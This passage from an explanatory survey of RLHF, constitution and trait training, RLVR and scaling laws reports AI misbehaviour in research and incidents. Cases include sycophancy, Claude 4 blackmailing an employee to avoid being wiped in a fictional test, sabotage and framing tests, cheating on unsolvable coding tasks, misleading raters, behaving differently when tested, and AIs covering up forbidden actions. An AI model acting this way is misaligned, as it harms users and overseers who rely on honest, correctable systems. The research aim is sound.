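Optimisation can amplify a slight bias in people's choices in the same way, and this is the main explanation for sycophancy. Suppose that 55% of the time, on some kind of question, labellers choose an answer that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it, perhaps because the correction is hard to check or sounds rude. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of only $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.20$. With $\beta=1$, the probability of a flattering answer rises from 10% to 12%. With $\beta=0.04$, its odds increase by a factor of about 150, and its probability rises from 10% to 94%.

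By the same arithmetic, optimisation would have all but eliminated the flattering answer if labellers had chosen it 45% of the time. So the explanation requires only that labellers choose the flattering answer slightly more than half the time on some kinds of question, not that they like flattery in general. It also assumes that the reward model learns the preference gap exactly and that training reaches the optimum, neither of which is quite true in practice.

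Sharma and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had a language model list the features that distinguished the answers in each pair, then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors, alongside truthfulness. This is evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user, although it depends on the language model having identified the features correctly.

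The reward model behind Claude 2, tested on 266 common misconceptions, scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer did much worse against a correction that also explained the error, but it still scored higher about 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Part of the problem was evidently that curt corrections are unpleasant to read, so better-written ones would help.

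Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, a deployed assistant of the time, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

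The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who rate them. Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers under time pressure and reported that they accepted wrong answers more often after the model had been trained with RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on ICLR Blogposts, identifies bugs in the experimental pipeline and argues that they threaten the conclusions, though it only partly shows that fixing them changes the results. It also objects that the experiment reveals little about ordinary RLHF, which uses feedback from annotators rather than users. This difference matters because an annotator judging somebody else's question has less reason to enjoy being agreed with. The withdrawn GPT-4o update did use feedback from users, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down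 ratings.

Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A developer that trains on such ratings will get a model that flatters users, and careful labelling can't fix this because users really do prefer those answers.

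The remedies mostly work by adding something other than raw approval to the training. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers from the same reward model by adding a request for truthfulness to the text it scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for remedies to ten faults, including sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and repeated the process. The best methods reduced each fault on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 had no test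 for sycophancy, so an agent of this kind would have had no score to improve.

### Behaviour set out in writing

Leading developers now define good behaviour in written documents rather than leaving it to raters' preferences. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and ranks those above instructions from users. It also prohibits sycophancy. Anthropic published a set of principles for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer constitution, which contains more explanation of reasons than rules.

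A document affects a model only once training puts it into the weights. In Anthropic's original constitutional method, from 2022, people supplied the preference labels for helpfulness and a model supplied those for harmlessness. Anthropic's 2024 character training used no human labels, though staff chose the traits and checked the results. Claude wrote messages that would bring out a trait such as curiosity, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. A preference model then learned from those rankings. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, also from 2024, trains a reasoning model to recall and apply the relevant part of a safety specification before it answers.

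By 2026 Anthropic was using all the available stages together. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about the constitution, written by a model in the style of pretraining text, then SFT on careful answers to difficult questions, and then reinforcement learning in varied environments. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than chat examples did. The researchers guess that a model learns facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a question-and-answer example might teach it that assistants make things up about themselves.

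The SFT examples can also pass on behaviour that nobody specified. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of Google's Gemini that appeared after SFT alone, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Much of this behaviour came from the model that had written the SFT answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. Human ratings of Gemini's answers played no part in this, so changing the ratings would fix it only indirectly.

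### How far the training carries over

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so it matters a great deal whether good behaviour in one setting extends to others. Kutasov and colleagues trace a well-known failure in Claude 4 to chat-based RLHF not generalising far enough. In a fictional test, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude 4 often blackmailed the employee. Nearly all of its training for helpfulness and harmlessness consisted of ordinary chat without tools, and the researchers think that in an unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. It misbehaved even more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

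They tried several kinds of SFT data on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the results over three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only answers that resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reasoned about values | 30 million | about 3% |
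| The same, more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of answers | – | 19% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right choice, in situations much like the test, barely helped. When the researchers used Anthropic's RLHF preference model to select the examples instead, the result was worse, apparently because the model's scores were a poor guide to proper conduct in such settings. Training on the advice data worked, although the data contained no tools and put the user, not the AI, in the difficult position. The benefit depended almost entirely on having Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it.

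Training on similar dilemmas lowered the score on these tests but not on a broader automated audit, so it mostly made the problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unrelated situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The advice data improved results on the audit as well as the tests.

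In one experiment, training on documents and stories, without any examples of the assistant's behaviour, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Reinforcement learning also improved the test scores somewhat faster when chat environments included tool descriptions, even though the tools were of no use for the task.

OpenAI's clearest positive result came a month later. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with invented conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with a rubric for its trait. A control model was trained with the same compute on ordinary data alone. The trait-trained model did better than the control on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its scores were 9.1 percentage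 points higher on average across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The effect carried over from one subject to others. A model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Given programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, against 14% for the control. In another run, the researchers kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved seven of them. The prompts therefore achieved little on their own, as did a reward for helpfulness, which is close to what early RLHF offered.

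Part of the trait-trained model's gain came from refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the control, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Users would count some of those refusals as faults. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain most of the gain.

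The trait-trained model was also less affected by a prompt telling it to give bad medical advice, which lowered its average score on health evaluations from 0.46 to 0.34, compared with a drop from 0.40 to 0.14 for the control. Both models responded equally well to a prompt asking for careful advice. The trait-trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on harmful medical answers better than a model from before reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this last comparison lacks the proper control, since any long reinforcement learning run might have made the model's behaviour harder to change.

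OpenAI did not release its data or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO and reproduced the main findings: better traits in subjects outside the training data, better alignment scores, and more resistance to harmful prompts. The effects were much weaker on two other open models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach those models anything, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either explanation would limit how much a frontier developer could expect from the method today.

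### Conflicting evidence on generalisation

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs before post-training. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. However, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.

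Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, which published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier. The update was partly a response to real incidents in which AI systems had attacked outside computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it draws on far more training runs than outsiders can see.

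These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In one project, Kutasov and colleagues found that most of the obvious data generalised badly, but after trying many variants they found the advice data, which generalised well. If a typical attempt fails and publications describe the few that worked, it is accurate to say that attempts "often" fail. The accounts also use different measures, and an average over dozens of benchmarks can rise while a rare and serious failure stays as common as before. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 evaluations used prompts taken from real traffic, and on those the trait-trained model's average advantage was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 overall. Some of the difference may come from models behaving better when they recognise a test.

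The training that comes afterwards probably matters most. Kutasov and colleagues reported that the benefit of constitutional documents survives reinforcement learning, but their training environments also targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's documents lost their effect under reasoning training, which rewards correct answers rather than character. Production models go through a great deal of reasoning training. An expensive experiment would settle much of this. Developers would add the constitutional documents, the advice data and the trait rewards to separate copies of one frontier-sized model, put every version through the same full run of mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then test them on long assignments that the people designing the data had never seen. A control with a plain helpfulness reward would show what ordinary preference training contributes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science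 of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to study the same question during training, by measuring which pressures make a trait more common. If honesty declined under the coding rewards, developers could then look for the tasks responsible instead of adding more documents at the start.

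## Whether human feedback can substitute for a larger model

In 2022, OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A year later, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of exams before and after RLHF, and its average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Human feedback thus made up for a large difference in size when the measure was people's preferences, but it barely changed exam scores, which measure something different.

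### Small models that people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The smallest InstructGPT won more of these comparisons than GPT-3 did. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT 85% of the time when they compared it directly with GPT-3.

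The prompts favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with requests that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. They also gave GPT-3 a prefix of examples to get it to follow instructions. Two researchers spent an hour each competing to find the best prefix. With the winning prefix, GPT-3 lost to the largest InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. The gap in Bradley-Terry scores fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so the prefix closed about half of it. The smallest InstructGPT still came out ahead of GPT-3.

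Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with summaries two years earlier. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from length, because the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models. Size still helped after RLHF, as the 6.7-billion-parameter version clearly beat the smaller one.

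RLHF also took little compute compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 used 3,640. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That was reasonable when most models had been through no RLHF, but it doesn't establish how much a second or tenth round would help.

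### Why the exam scores hardly moved

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with and without RLHF only on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI left out the written answers because its way of collecting them probably rewarded instruction-following, which would have favoured the RLHF version. The comparison therefore omits much of what RLHF improves.

Scores on some individual exams also changed considerably after RLHF, even though the average held steady. GPT-4's score rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. It fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics and from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the chemistry paper has 60 questions and the rise there amounts to seven more correct answers.

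People can prefer a small model trained with human feedback to a larger base model even if the small model does worse on exams. As a made-up example, suppose the large model is able to answer 80% of customers' requests but tries to answer only 30% of them, and just continues the text for the rest. It would give a useful answer to 24% of requests. A small model that is able to answer 40% and tries 95% of the time would give a useful answer to 38%. On a multiple-choice exam, both models have to pick an option, so the large model would score 80% and the small one 40%.

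On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 56%, compared with 79% for the larger GPT-3 model that labellers liked less. RLHF had made the small model better at using what it had learned in pretraining, but had not given it the larger model's knowledge.

The kind of request in the training data matters too. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18% were the classification and question-answering tasks that dominate public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of such tasks. Labellers liked both versions slightly less than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts that resembled real use.

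### The alignment tax

RLHF can also lower benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues call this drop the *alignment tax*, and worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use more capable but unaligned models. The table gives the scores they reported on four tests, with worked examples included in each prompt. All the models have 175 billion parameters except the one in the last column.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text | The same, 1.3B |
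|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (next sentence) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

SFT had already cost the model some of its ability in translation, and reinforcement learning took away more. The remedy was to mix pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Alongside each update for reward, the model also trained to predict ordinary text, which adds a term to the objective:

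$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\left[\ln\pi(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. The term recovered most of the lost performance without much effect on labellers' preferences, but it doubled the training time. It also worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while InstructGPT scored 15.2 even with the pretraining text.

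Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier version, to 100 times its usual weight. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The results were similar when they measured the distance from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it puts little direct constraint on how the policy handles a French sentence or a table of census figures.

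Chat training can still weaken a model's other skills. Meta's chat training reduced mathematical ability, and the remedy was again to mix math back into the training.

### The view that post-training only brings out ability

If RLHF mostly teaches a model to use what it knows, a developer might get the same effect with far less effort. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LIMA* (2023) by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. Under their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

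LIMA's researchers chose its 1,000 training examples carefully. Four hundred came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of comparisons.

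Other tests in the paper support the hypothesis more directly. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies failed in test conversations. The researchers then added 30 example conversations, hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch. Afterward, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, using up to sixteen times as many examples from one source did not improve the replies, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

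The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence against RLHF than it looks. The two models were built on different base models, so LIMA's win doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA. The main results, like InstructGPT's, are ratings of answers, which depend heavily on how the answers are written. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. The group that wrote these was separate from the group that wrote training prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that the two had been in close contact. Zhou and colleagues also say that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a bad answer.

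*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such experiments show only that simple methods can align a model to some degree, and don't measure how much of what full alignment teaches is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague, because nobody has precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Its supporters have variously cited a model's ability to adapt after a few examples, after changes to a few parameters, or with only a good prompt. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

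LIMA's 1,000 training examples come to about 750,000 tokens, or roughly 3 megabytes of text, while the model's weights take up 130 gigabytes. Such a small amount of added information produced a large change in behaviour, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the weights. But this doesn't limit what further training could add. For example, if a one-line instruction makes a model write in French, the model must already have known French, but another month of training might still improve its French.

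### What more compute buys

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied the effects of scaling up RLHF itself. They trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, varying the sizes of the policy and reward models (about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters), the number of answers per prompt, the amount of training data and the algorithm.

More answers per prompt helped at first. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, for a nine-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO:

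| Reward model | Before RLHF | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 50.7 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Going from 4 answers to 16 quadrupled the amount of text generated but added less than a point. The larger reward model was a better use of compute, although its advantage was much smaller in training than in picking the best of several answers. GRPO gave almost the same results as PPO. More prompts didn't help much either. The researchers had over 200,000, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then flattened while the reward kept climbing.

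Larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the nine-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. The gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the smaller reward model's limitations may not be the only cause. Larger policies start with better answers and may have less left to gain, as Gao and colleagues found with their synthetic reward. If so, RLHF narrows the gap between small and large models on such tests but does not close it.

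Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less well than pretraining, but their experiments only partly concern human feedback. They trained the reward model on preferences for chat and on correctness labels for mathematics and code, which together made up 60% of the data. Most of their tests measured reasoning. On a chat test, the smaller reward model did better than the larger one, and using 16 answers per prompt gave worse results than using fewer. The researchers suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in people's preferences. Such overfitting would be a serious obstacle to scaling RLHF, but one chat test from 2024 isn't enough to establish it.

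Scaling did work for the reward model's training data. The model's ability to pick good answers improved almost linearly as the number of mathematics problems grew, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones.

Later work suggests that the plateau depends on how developers use their data. Shen and colleagues gained more from a selected tenth of their new prompts than from all of them. They chose that tenth with a small model and used the same selection for a much larger one, so developers may not have to repeat the selection at full size. The DeepMind system that picks informative pairs needed far fewer simulated choices than ordinary RLHF. Both methods make RLHF more efficient, but neither comes close to the steady improvement over many orders of magnitude that developers get from pretraining.

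### The parallel dispute over verifiable rewards

Researchers have argued much more about whether RLVR creates new ability or only brings out what the base model already has. RLVR experiments involve no human feedback, so they provide only indirect evidence about RLHF, but they allow a more precise test because a program can check thousands of attempts.

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

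$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after RLVR it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. Averaged over the two problems, the chance of success on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6% to 45%. With 16 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has a 55% average chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 50% for the trained model. With 256 attempts, the base model's chance exceeds 99%, while the trained model's stays at 50% because it can no longer solve B.

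Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and questions about images. In nearly every test, models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) were ahead of their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

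With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same crossover appeared in coding, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by guessing. The base models' successes were therefore mostly not due to luck. The researchers also argued that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they analyzed only two problems to support this.

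*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after a short period of reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model could already solve all 29 with random sampling. It solved 23.5% on the first attempt, 60% within four attempts and all of them within 64.

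### Whether a falling pass@k rules out new ability

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 would fall even if training did create new ability. A typical run tries each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one success in 256 attempts is almost certain. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the score on other problems. Since most updates go to such problems, average pass@256 falls, hiding any gains on problems that have become solvable.

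The argument slightly overstates how settled those problems are. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still succeed at least once in about 8% of sets of eight attempts, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 92%. But the experiments support the main point. After a seven-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, it could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. Much of this loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

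Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal in such cases, so they gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, which makes the model's usual mistakes less likely and other approaches more likely. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's level. A refined version also improved pass@1 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@256 exceeded the base model's by 0.4 points or less on three of them. On the fourth, the 30-problem 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems solved.

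Failing 256 times also does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of the problems that "became solvable" were probably already solvable on rare attempts that the first test missed. Similarly, a base model's success on its 200th attempt shows that a solution has some probability, which is a weak sense of being able to solve a problem. The reweighting formula gives a nonzero probability to any answer the reference model could write, so in that sense a base model can solve any problem with enough attempts.

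*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Training on problems the model can already solve makes each step more reliable, until the model can complete longer solutions. For a thirty-step problem, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 90% raises pass@256 from almost zero to almost 100%. Training can therefore make a problem solvable in practice by improving only steps the model could already do.

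### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), like earlier work, reports that many experiments stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Whenever progress stalled, the developers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the KL penalty stopped pulling the model back to its starting point. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles.

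Those are large gains, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the base model would have done as well if given more attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better evidence. It cites puzzles that a base model did poorly on but learned to solve through prolonged training, and it adds synthetic problems designed to require strategies the model had not learned. With staged training, the model completely solved one family of these problems. It's less clear how far this extends to ordinary mathematics, where pretraining has already covered most of the methods. Longer training made results worse in experiments by Chen and colleagues, which repeated a single set of mathematics problems without resets. The variety of tasks probably matters as much as the number of training steps.

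Studies of the models' internal workings have not settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and grew steadily, and interprets this as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final choice of output but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both can be right because they cover different parts of the model's processing.

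Part of the improvement from short runs comes from learning to present answers in the expected format. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the grader accepted a correct answer in any marked box, so some apparent mistakes had been formatting failures. LIMA's model learned much the same thing from its training examples.

Even if RLVR only sharpened existing ability, it would still be valuable, because a person usually asks a question once, and picking the one correct answer out of 256 requires a reliable checker. Yue and colleagues also found plenty of room for sharpening, since the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with all six algorithms they compared. In chat, where no program can find the best of 256 answers, RLHF is mostly for making a good answer come first.

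Learning from a stronger model expands ability more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger R1, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) needed very few solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. A small model can therefore acquire some of a larger model's ability after pretraining, but the larger model has to be trained first.

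## What scale and data quality contribute

Developers can predict quite accurately how much adding parameters and tokens will lower a model's pretraining loss. They have no comparable formula for the effect of better text, so most of the evidence on data quality comes from training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

### What a tenfold rise in compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

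$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as parameters and tokens increase. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. Rounding in the published paper caused most of the misfit, and a fitting program that had stopped too early caused the rest. Their corrected constants are $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$.

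The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, to the earlier model Gopher, and to two hypothetical models with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
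| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| A hundred times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Compute grows with parameters times tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply each by about 3.2. That cuts the parameter and token terms of the loss by about a third each, but the total loss falls by less than 3% because most of it is a floor that scale doesn't reduce. The model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of 7.2 equally likely choices to 6.8. Another tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what remains of the two terms, so the loss falls by a smaller amount.

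Gopher used about as much training compute as Chinchilla but is four times as large, so its data term is much bigger than its size term. The formula implies that a balanced model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. Chinchilla also did better on tests, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

All this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, on one large set of training runs, had about a third of the error when predicting results for models larger than those used for the fit, but was hardly better for the predictions that extrapolated furthest.

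Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of open post-trained models to estimate, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% exceeded. On four of six benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, this score barely changed from one period to the next. On competition mathematics, it kept rising at the same compute. Base models already came close to it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but fell far below it in mathematics and instruction following. So pretraining compute seems to set a fairly firm limit on some abilities, while better data and post-training keep raising the limit on others. The models are a self-selected sample from public leaderboards, and a new training recipe could still shift any of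 these limits.

### Training past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. That budget does not include the compute needed to run the model after training. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so running a model half the size takes about half as much compute.

Under the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or just over 100 per parameter, and 30% more training compute than Chinchilla to match its loss. Because the smaller model uses less compute per generated token, it would offset the extra training compute after generating about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need 21 times as many training tokens as Chinchilla and five times the training compute. One with fewer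 than about 11 billion parameters could never reach the same loss, because the formula's size term alone would be too large.

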